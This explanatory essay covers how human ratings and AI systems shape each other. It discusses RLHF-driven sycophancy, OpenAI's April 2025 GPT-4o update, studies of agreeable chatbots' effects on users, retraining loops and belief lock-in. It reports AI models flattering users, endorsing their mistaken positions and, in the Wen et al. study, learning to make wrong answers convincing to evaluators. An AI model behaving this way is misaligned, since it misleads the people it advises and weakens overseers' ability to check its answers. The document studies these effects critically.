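Votes on Chatbot Arena produce a ranking, but developers can also use people's ratings to change how a chatbot answers. In RLHF, they usually start by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so they take part only in the first step, and the chatbot learns from the reward model's predictions of their judgement.

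Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give developers a cheaper kind of rating. Unlike paid raters, the users who click them are judging answers to their own questions. If a user asks whether a colleague was being unreasonable, an answer that takes the user's side also flatters them. Because each click rates a single answer, clicks can drift as Arena's "both are bad" votes did.

### How training enlarges a slight preference

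Raters seem to encourage *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing ratings in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training strengthens such a preference. Their analysis covers reward models that use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's ratings. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model will then score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the chatbot's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

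$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose also that the chatbot agreed with the false belief 40% of the time before training, and that answers differ only in whether they agree.

| Training pressure, β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
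| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 83% |

Raters who were almost evenly divided can thus produce a chatbot that agrees most of the time, much as the network in the London faces experiment exaggerated a slight lean in its labels. Real answers differ in accuracy, clarity and length, so training may not favour agreement. With weak training pressure, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to increase it. A chatbot that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would change little, because there would be few agreeing answers to reinforce.

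Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in score were common in their computational experiments. They propose lowering the scores of agreeing answers just enough to stop the chatbot from becoming more sycophantic during training. This would not remove existing sycophancy, and developers could use it only against a bias they had thought to look for.

All of this can happen without any change in human judgement. If raters preferred agreement 55% of the time for decades, each new chatbot would still learn to agree too much. In a human-AI feedback loop, using the chatbot would also change that preference. If years of flattering answers moved raters from 55% to 60%, training with β = 10 would produce agreement 97% of the time instead of 83%.

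### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

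Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no release test that measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

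OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between answers and how much people use the model. The company was therefore using approval both to train the model and to check the result. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and testing, whatever the quality of its advice. The testers' unease was the closest thing to an outside check, and it was hard to weigh against figures from real users.

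After two days of monitoring the full release, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. On the Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good
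- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

This account establishes that OpenAI used users' ratings to train ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from those ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT had changed what people liked, since users may have enjoyed agreement just as much before they ever used a chatbot.

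### Advice that takes the user's side

It is fairly easy to show that a chatbot has agreed with a false claim, but harder to check whether it was right to take a user's side in a personal dispute. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

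They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the average answer after sycophantic replies minus the average after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

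| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where people already had memories and opinions. In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical chatbot replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

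Neither giving replies a friendlier tone nor labelling them as human-written detectably changed these judgements. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its content influenced them about equally either way. Simply telling users that advice comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to protect them.

It's less clear whether the sycophantic replies made people more stubborn, the critical ones persuaded them to apologise, or both. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. A critical reply wouldn't always be better, since some people who ask whether they should apologise have done nothing wrong. In the imagined disputes, though, the Reddit community had already judged the participant's side to be at fault.

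Participants rated the agreeable AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and reported a 13% higher likelihood of returning to it. Cheng and colleagues warn that this preference could create a feedback loop, because developers who train on user satisfaction will reward sycophancy.

That loop closes only if a developer uses the ratings. The researchers analysed the participants' ratings, but no later chatbot was trained on them. If a company trained its chatbot only on whether answers were correct, users could like flattery without making the next version more flattering. A company could also use ratings to decide which version to release, without training on them, as OpenAI did with its A/B test.

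*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different loop, in which people enjoy agreeable answers, return for more and grow more dependent on them. This loop requires no retraining, so it could continue even if every company stopped collecting ratings.

### Convincing but wrong

A chatbot can win approval through flattery without giving better answers. It could also learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small language models that are now well out of date. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

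The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model trained to predict people's verdicts on similar arguments, and once with one trained to predict votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they simulated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. They then gave 35 experienced readers 3 minutes to judge each answer about a story, and 10 students 10 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know which answers came from a model trained with RLHF.

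| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators judged the answers less accurately than if they had tossed a coin. Wen and colleagues describe RLHF as weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the training changed the answers rather than the people. Nobody tested for carry-over, which would mean that the evaluators later became worse at judging ordinary answers.

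A later examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much this experiment reveals about normal RLHF. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward models didn't see the stories at all. When they reran the training, the chatbot learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time and argue for it.

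Chandna and colleagues then trained a newer model with the full stories and some other changes, using a reward model based on general human preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They didn't repeat the human evaluation and reran only one of the three settings. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because the human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either.

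The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when training rewards arguments that nobody can check. A reward model that isn't given the story can only reward an argument for sounding right. ChatGPT users who ask about an unfamiliar tax rule are in a similar position when they click thumbs-up. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. Their doubts are about the usual kind of RLHF, in which paid annotators can have the evidence in front of them.

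### Why agreement is the easier route

A chatbot can win approval by persuading users that it is right or by agreeing with what they already think. How users react to being contradicted determines which method training favours. Suppose 100 users hold the same false belief. If the chatbot agrees with them, 70 click thumbs-up. If it corrects them, 40 are persuaded and click thumbs-up, and the rest are annoyed. Training will favour agreement unless the correction persuades more than 70 users.

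People seem to rate an AI lower when it disagrees with them about matters in which they have a stake. Participants trusted the critical chatbot less than the agreeable one when they discussed their own disputes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a further experiment, in which 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral. The agreeable one was the choice of 54.6% when asked which they would most like to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In the earlier co-writing experiment, too, people noticed an assistant's slant more often when they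 disagreed with it.

Yet people in the faces experiment, who had little reason to hold a firm view, often changed their answers when an AI contradicted them. Wen's evaluators had no opinion about the story before they read the AI's argument. Training on approval seems likely to reward chatbots for persuading users who have no view of their own and for agreeing with users who have a strong one.

A persuasive chatbot with a bias pushes all its users in the same direction, as the network did with its sad faces, whereas an agreeable chatbot makes each side of a quarrel more confident in its own position. Users of an agreeable chatbot therefore need not come to share any opinion, but they might come to share a standard, such as expecting a good adviser to be on their side.

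### Days and weeks of use

If using chatbots changes that standard, researchers should see the change when they follow the same people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or information from a questionnaire, while others started afresh each day.

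Ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.14 points a day, or by about half a point between the first session and the last. They rose in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot had no memory and so learned nothing about the person. Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness rose at the same rate, and people became more willing to follow its advice. Ratings of how appropriate its answers were stayed flat, so participants weren't simply giving higher marks for everything.

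The voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to satisfy over many months, whereas these participants became easier to impress over five days. The same person could do both, warming to a particular chatbot during the first few days but expecting more from chatbots in general as better ones appear. Participants may also have learned to ask better questions. Akbulut and colleagues had no group without AI, so they can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of spending a week thinking about relationships and filling in surveys. They also analysed only people who finished all five sessions, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

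Ibrahim's team ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 people used an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or used none. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations. People felt increasingly understood by both the neutral and the agreeable chatbots, and the feeling grew faster with the agreeable one. No other measure taken after each session rose, including helpfulness, whereas usefulness rose over five days in the other trial.

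| Outcome, on a 7-point scale | Neutral chatbot | Agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much better people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.70 | 5.51 |

People who used the agreeable chatbot didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more of friends and family, which would be a case of a moving reference point. In their analysis, the narrower gap between chatbot and humans accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. That fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't manipulate the gap separately, so the narrower gap might be a sign of the dissatisfaction rather than its cause. The fall was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

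People's preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice was also 0.37 points weaker with agreeable chatbots than with the neutral one. This difference appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks, with little sign that it kept growing.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 1,015 participants in such a trial. They counted messages that asked the chatbot to make a personal judgement or decision for the user, such as whether to leave a job, rather than to give information or help the user think it through. These made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 4.4% to the balanced one and 5.5% to the challenging one. Because the agreeable and challenging chatbots had similar rates, flattery may not explain the difference. People may ask for more judgements from a chatbot that readily gives them, whether or not it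 agrees with them.

The trends over the three weeks did not differ detectably between the three chatbots (*p* = 0.990). If agreement had made people steadily more reliant, the gap between the agreeable and balanced chatbots should have widened. But three weeks may be too short to show this, and the logs record only what people asked, not whether they followed the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* also analysed about 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their chat histories. Over time, a growing share of their personal questions asked the AI to decide for them or to interpret a situation. But the chatbots were also changing, and nobody had assigned these people to a type of chatbot. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common kind of request.

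None of these trials tested whether using an agreeable chatbot changes how people rate other chatbots, so they can't show whether ratings create a feedback loop. Researchers could test this by giving people either an agreeable or a balanced chatbot for several weeks, then having everyone rate the same new set of answers, some of which correct the user. If the agreeable group rated the corrections lower than the balanced group did, exposure would have changed the kind of ratings that developers use.

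### Rating advice after acting on it

Developers could also collect better ratings by waiting until people have used the advice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompted people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, and again when a related email suggested they might have acted on it. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

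Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 conversations, and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed 23 times, and fell in 20 of those cases. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed, so a thumbs-up at the time of the conversation would have rewarded a wrong answer.

The evidence is only suggestive, because so few people took part. The fall in trust was barely significant (*p* = 0.045), and the other four reported measures did not reach significance. Most of the conversations were about homework. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Being asked to reconsider may itself have made people more critical, and one participant said the repeated surveys drew attention to how often the chatbot was overly affirming.

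Delaying a user's rating of a chatbot's answer helps only if something happens in the meantime that could reveal a mistake. Faulty code may crash, or a colleague may correct a misstated policy, but someone whom a chatbot has talked out of apologising to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. If the friendship weakens, they may conclude that the chatbot was right about the friend. Their late rating would then be as favourable as an early one, and the developer might trust it more.

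In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please at first and disappoint later. But it could backfire with personal advice, since people in the three-week trial felt better understood by the agreeable chatbot as time went on. Developers would learn more by asking users what happened than by asking whether they were still satisfied. For example, someone who followed advice about a quarrel can report whether the two people are speaking again, even if they still think the chatbot was right to take their side.

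## The knapsack study: models retrained on decisions they helped people make

Asking users what happened after they followed a chatbot's advice would give developers better data, but the advice may have caused some of what happened. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default, which makes a default more likely. The paper calls a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome. If the bank retrains its model every year, each version learns from loans that the previous version helped to price.

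Write θ for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ for its error on a case Z. Retraining then chooses the settings that best fit the data from the last round:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model when small changes to the model have only small effects on the data, given some conditions on how the error is measured. A stable model may still be a bad one. For example, a bank could predict many defaults and charge high interest rates that cause them, so its predictions would prove accurate each year.

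*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) extended the idea to people who see a model's recommendation when they decide. The model affects what they record but not the truth. A diagnosis, for example, doesn't change which disease a patient has. The company deploying the model trains the next one to match those records because finding out the truth would cost too much. Hospitals that retrain on their own records can be in this position.

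### Paths that climb and paths that fall

Let *u* be the average quality of a model's recommendations, measured against the truth. Sühr and colleagues define the *collaborative characteristic function* as the quality of the decisions people make with that model:

$$\Delta(u)=u+\delta(u),$$

where δ is what people add to the recommendations or take away from them. If the next model copies people's decisions perfectly, its quality will be Δ(*u*), and people will then add to or take away from that. The process reaches a *stable point* when δ is zero, so that the decisions are exactly as good as the recommendations. If people never make recommendations worse on average, quality can only rise or stay level on the way there. If they never improve them, it can only fall or stay level.

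When people make some models better and others worse, the outcome can depend on the starting model. In an invented example, the staff of two hospitals respond to models in the same way. They build on the advice of a good model but make mistakes of their own when a bad one misleads them. Their decisions score 1.5*u* − 30, with a minimum of 30 and a maximum of 90.

| Round | First hospital's model | Its staff's decisions | Second hospital's model | Its staff's decisions |
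|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 66 | 56 | 54 |
| 2 | 66 | 69 | 54 | 51 |
| 3 | 69 | 73.5 | 51 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 73.5 | 80.3 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 90 | 39.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |

The difference between the models grows from 8 points to 60 points. By the sixth round, each model agrees completely with the staff who use it, so a company that measured only agreement would give both models a perfect score. A model that started at exactly 60 would stay there, so 60 is also a stable point, but the slightest disturbance would move the model up or down.

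If the staff accepted every recommendation, Δ(*u*) would equal *u* everywhere, so every level of quality would be stable and retraining would make a poor model no better or worse.

### Packing a knapsack

To measure this function, researchers need to know the correct answers, which the company doesn't. Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem because a computer can find the best answer. Players pick from items with different weights and values, and try to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, and three items weigh 6, 5 and 5 and are worth 7, 5 and 5. A player who takes the most valuable item has no room for another and scores 70%, because the other two items fit together and are worth 10. The puzzles in the experiment had 18 items and a time limit of three minutes. Filling the knapsack at random scored about 60%.

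In all, 1,408 people in the UK completed the study, solving ten puzzles each. The researchers excluded 119 who had reloaded the page or used the back button, leaving 1,289.

Participants received £2.00 if they averaged at least 70%. Some could also earn a bonus of 2p, 10p or 20p for each point above 70, so an average of 85% paid £2.00 without a bonus and £2.30, £3.50 or £5.00 with one. The bonuses made no detectable difference to scores. People without one averaged 89.7%, and the bonus groups averaged between 88.6% and 90%, with the 20p group lowest. But scores were already high, and the researchers varied the bonus only among people who had no model to help them, so the result doesn't show whether money could persuade people to take good advice more often.

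Another 893 people, all on the 10p bonus, either worked alone or saw recommendations from one of six models. Those who worked alone averaged 90.9%. The last column of the table compares the other participants with this group, after adjusting for time spent on each puzzle.

| Model's average score | People who saw its recommendations | Their score against people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 71.7% | 64 | −1.3 points |
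| 80.0% | 78 | +0.1 |
| 84.4% | 194 | +0.5 |
| 88.4% | 179 | +1.5 |
| 89.9% | 70 | +2.5 |
| 92.0% | 191 | +2.1 |

Without the adjustment, people averaged 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest. They beat the weakest model by about 17.5 points but the strongest by only 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.46).

Beating a weak model is not very impressive, since people working alone would have beaten it too. The results for the 88.4% and 89.9% models are more interesting because people did better with these models than without them, even though both models were slightly worse at the task than people. Presumably the models found some combinations that people missed.

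The weakest model may have lowered its users' scores. They scored 1.5 points below people working alone, which could be chance (*p* = 0.147), but the adjusted difference of 1.3 points probably isn't (*p* < 0.01). It is hard to say which comparison is better, because the adjustment accounts for time spent on a puzzle, and bad advice could itself change that time.

People also sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. Suppose that, in 100 puzzles with a 92% model, people improve the solution by 6 points in 30 cases and worsen it by 6 in 20. They will average 92.6%, but would have averaged 93.8% if they had kept the model's solution in those 20 cases. In the experiment, this loss grew as the models improved. People followed better models more often, but when they departed from one, they were much more likely to submit something worse.

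An employer could prevent the loss by having the computer submit the more valuable solution. A hospital can't do this with diagnoses, because there is no number on the screen for comparing how close two diagnoses are to the truth.

### One round of data

Sühr and colleagues trained all six models in advance on puzzles with optimal solutions and tested them side by side. Retraining models on participants' decisions and giving them to new participants, round after round, would have cost too much, so they inferred what would happen. A company that started with the 72% model would collect decisions of about 89% quality, train a model of that quality, collect better decisions with it, and settle at around 92%. Quality doesn't fall on any path in the tested range, so the downward spiral remains a theoretical possibility.

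The inference depends on each model copying people's decisions perfectly. After the experiment, the researchers trained some models on participants' answers to check that the quality of their six models was realistic. The new models varied widely in quality, although perfect copies would all have scored about as well as the participants. If each new model scored 4 points below the decisions it was trained on, model quality would stop changing at the point where people add 4 points. Based on the adjusted figures, that point is a model quality of about 88%.

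Two models with the same score can also affect people differently. A model that learned from people would tend to repeat their mistakes, which they are less likely to notice than the mistakes of a model that learned from optimal solutions, which may look odd to them. The experiment may therefore overstate how much people would improve a retrained model.

The evidence for a stable point at 92% is also weak. It rests on a small difference, at the edge of the tested range, that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. When they counted only perfect solutions, people were still clearly improving on the best model, so there was no stable point in that range. Progress has to stop somewhere, since nobody can improve on a model that scores 100%, but it might stop well above 92%.

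Participants never worked alone after using a model, so the experiment didn't test for carry-over.

### Labels that begin as suggestions

Companies do retrain models on labels that began as the models' own suggestions. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a program that outlines every object matching a phrase such as "yellow school bus". A version of the program proposed outlines, and people accepted, rejected or redrew them. Meta retrained the program on the results six times in one phase of the project and seven in the next. It also trained AI checkers on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines, which roughly doubled the labelling rate.

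The finished program was about twice as accurate as existing systems, so the feedback loop evidently improved accuracy, although the program's design had improved too. But if people had accepted slightly loose outlines, the AI checkers would have learned to accept them too. Outlines that people drew without seeing a proposal would be a good test of this.

How much such retraining improves a model depends on which mistakes people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors and had experts' answers for comparison. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Each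 person saw only ten tables, so these rates are based on very few examples.

Suppose a company trained its next model on these answers, and the model learned whichever answer was more common. It would stop swapping digits but keep misapplying the rules, because most people had approved those mistakes. Quality would rise and then level off, and the errors hardest to see would remain.

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference here either. People who had to type in corrections let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a company's choice of annotators could affect where a model ends up after retraining.

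Schroeder and colleagues found that agreement between annotators can mislead a company that has no expert answers to check against. When people tagged conversations without help, the five annotators unanimously chose only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, they unanimously chose between 28% and 38% of them, depending on how the page displayed them. Agreement rose because everybody had seen the same suggestions, so the rise wasn't evidence that the tags were right.

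*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes a way to correct for annotators' tendency to confirm what they are shown. If annotators accept a proposed label at rate *A*, and bias alone would produce a rate of *b*, the corrected support for the label is roughly (*A* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With 70% acceptance and a bias of 20%, that gives 62.5%. To estimate the bias, developers need some labels from people who saw no proposal, and these take longer to collect. If those people had already worked with the model, its influence could carry over and make the bias look smaller than it is.

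### What people know without the model

Retraining can recover from a bad start if the data also contain something the model doesn't influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this a *stable signal*. The time people spend watching a video, for example, depends partly on how good it is and partly on how prominently a website displays it, which depends on the site's own prediction. If the stable signal is *f*\* and the current prediction is *f*ₜ, retraining gives

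$$f_{t+1}=\alpha f^{*}+\beta f_t,$$

where α and β are the strengths of the two influences. When β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at α*f*\*/(1 − β), wherever they started. When β is larger, they would grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty on large predictions still makes them settle in proportion to the stable signal. The site would then rank its videos correctly, even if it got the watching times wrong.

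The same equation describes a doctor who takes a weighted average of their own estimate and a model's. Suppose the doctor's own estimate of a patient's risk is 20%, the model's is 40%, and the doctor gives the model's estimate 80% of the weight. The doctor records 36%. A model retrained on such records will predict 36%, the next will predict 32.8%, and after ten rounds the prediction will be about 22%. The prediction keeps approaching the doctor's own 20%, even though the doctor always gives the model's estimate four times as much weight as their own.

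This works only if the doctor's own estimate doesn't change. If carry-over also moves it a tenth of the way towards the model's estimate in each round, the two will meet at about 26.7%. The doctor's estimate will then have shifted by a third of the original gap, and further retraining won't reverse that. If the real risk was 20%, the doctor has absorbed part of the model's error, but if it was 40%, carry-over has preserved some of the model's greater accuracy, which retraining would otherwise have erased.

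## Belief lock-in: a model of many users and one AI

A doctor who keeps an independent opinion can pull a retrained model back towards that opinion. But when many people share one AI and each treats its answers as new evidence, they can become certain of something false. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this process mathematically, simulates it with language models and looks for signs of it in real conversations with ChatGPT. The paper uses *lock-in* to mean that a belief dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

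In the model, all users are trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each round, every user takes a new reading that is noisy but right on average. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and shows them all the result. The users don't talk to one another. Each combines their own readings with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to whichever comes with higher confidence.

It is convenient to count confidence in readings, so that a belief with a confidence of 5 carries as much weight as the average of five readings. Suppose a user has taken $n$ readings with an average of $\bar{x}$, and the AI reports an estimate $m$ with confidence $C$. The user's new belief is then

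$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n\bar{x}+\lambda_2 C m}{n+\lambda_2 C},\qquad \text{confidence}=n+\lambda_2 C.$$

The weight λ2 is the user's trust in the AI. A user with a weight of 1 takes the AI's confidence at face value, while a user with a weight of 0.1 counts ten readings' worth of that confidence as one reading's worth. The AI likewise gives each user's belief a weight of λ1.

### Counting one reading four times

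Suppose Ann's only reading is 10, Ben's is 20, and they and the AI trust one another completely. The AI pools the readings into an estimate of 15 with a confidence of 2. Ann should adopt this estimate, but she treats it as independent evidence and combines it with her own reading, which the AI has already included. Ben does the same.

| | Times Ann counts her own reading | Times Ann counts Ben's | Ann's confidence | Ann's estimate |
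|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| After the first round | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13.3 |
| After the second round | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14.3 |

In the second round, the AI pools two beliefs, each with a confidence of 3, so it reports 15 with a confidence of 6. Ann adds her own reading again, which raises her confidence to 7, though only two readings exist.

Her estimate is still reasonable, but she will now respond too little to new evidence. If her next reading is 30, the average of all three readings is 20, but Ann gives the AI's last report the weight of six readings, so her estimate moves only to 16.3.

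She couldn't fix this by asking the AI to leave out what she had told it, because Ben's belief already contains her reading from the first round. After the second round, she would still count four readings when there are only two. To count correctly, she would need to know where every belief in the pool came from.

### When old evidence outgrows new

With N agents, including the AI, there are N − 1 users. If each user starts with one reading's worth of confidence, the AI counts (N − 1)λ1, and each user gets back (N − 1)λ1λ2. Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs approach the truth if this product is 1 or less, and that they almost certainly never reach it if

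$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

With N = 101, two weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Users and the AI can discount each other's confidence almost tenfold, and their beliefs can still lock in.

If the product is 0.9, a reading comes back to each user with 0.9 of its original weight, then 0.81, then 0.73. These echoes add up to nine times the original reading. Every new reading is repeated in the same way, so later evidence can still correct earlier evidence. If the product is 1.1, each echo is larger than the one before. After 100 trips round the loop, a reading from the first round has an echo almost 14,000 times its original weight, so a new reading hardly matters.

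The same reasoning covers other patterns of trust. Qiu and colleagues put all the trust weights into a matrix and show that lock-in depends on whether its largest eigenvalue, the rate at which circulating confidence grows, is above 1. They also ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they still did, but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

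The printed theorem uses the symbol for users' private averages, but the proof concerns their combined beliefs. This matters because the private averages do approach the truth as readings accumulate. Every user eventually has enough evidence to find the right answer alone, but gives that evidence almost no weight compared with the AI's report.

### How wrong do they end up?

The theorem proves that the final belief is false but doesn't give the size of the error, which can be calculated from the paper's equations. The table shows the typical final error with 100 users, as a percentage of the typical error of a single reading. The last column includes one AI reading per round, because the AI also takes readings in the paper's general set-up.

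| Trust weights | AI only pools beliefs | AI also takes readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 each (product of 1.1) | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1 each (product of 100) | 7% to 10% | 10% to 33% |

Just above the threshold, people lock in to a belief that is almost exactly right. Their error of 1.5% is what they would get by averaging about 42 readings from each of the 100 users. The error is this small because repeated evidence takes many rounds to crowd out new evidence, and by then the pool contains thousands of readings.

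Under complete trust, the first round or two almost entirely determine the later estimates. The table shows ranges because beliefs take two rounds to go around the loop, so the estimates end up alternating between two values. The 33% comes from the AI's first reading. All 100 users adopt that reading and pass it back, and the AI counts it as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

The errors stay small only if the readings are unbiased and the truth doesn't change. If everyone's early readings came from a faulty instrument, people would keep their mistaken belief even after somebody repaired the instrument. If doctors had locked in to the right dose of a drug and the disease then became resistant, new cases would barely change their minds. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry that people will become unable to learn than that they will be far from the truth when they do.

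### How much depends on the assumptions

Trust is fixed in the model, though Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes slowly, provided the product stays above some level greater than 1. Users who noticed the AI's mistakes might lower their trust enough to push the product below that level. If users in the example above cut their weight from 0.105 to 0.09, the product would fall to 0.94. The old echoes would then fade and beliefs would start moving towards the truth again, reversing the lock-in.

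With a million users, two weights of 0.001 would reach the lock-in threshold. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that a large number of users makes lock-in almost inevitable, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. The result also depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If it reported the average user's confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ2. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many users it had.

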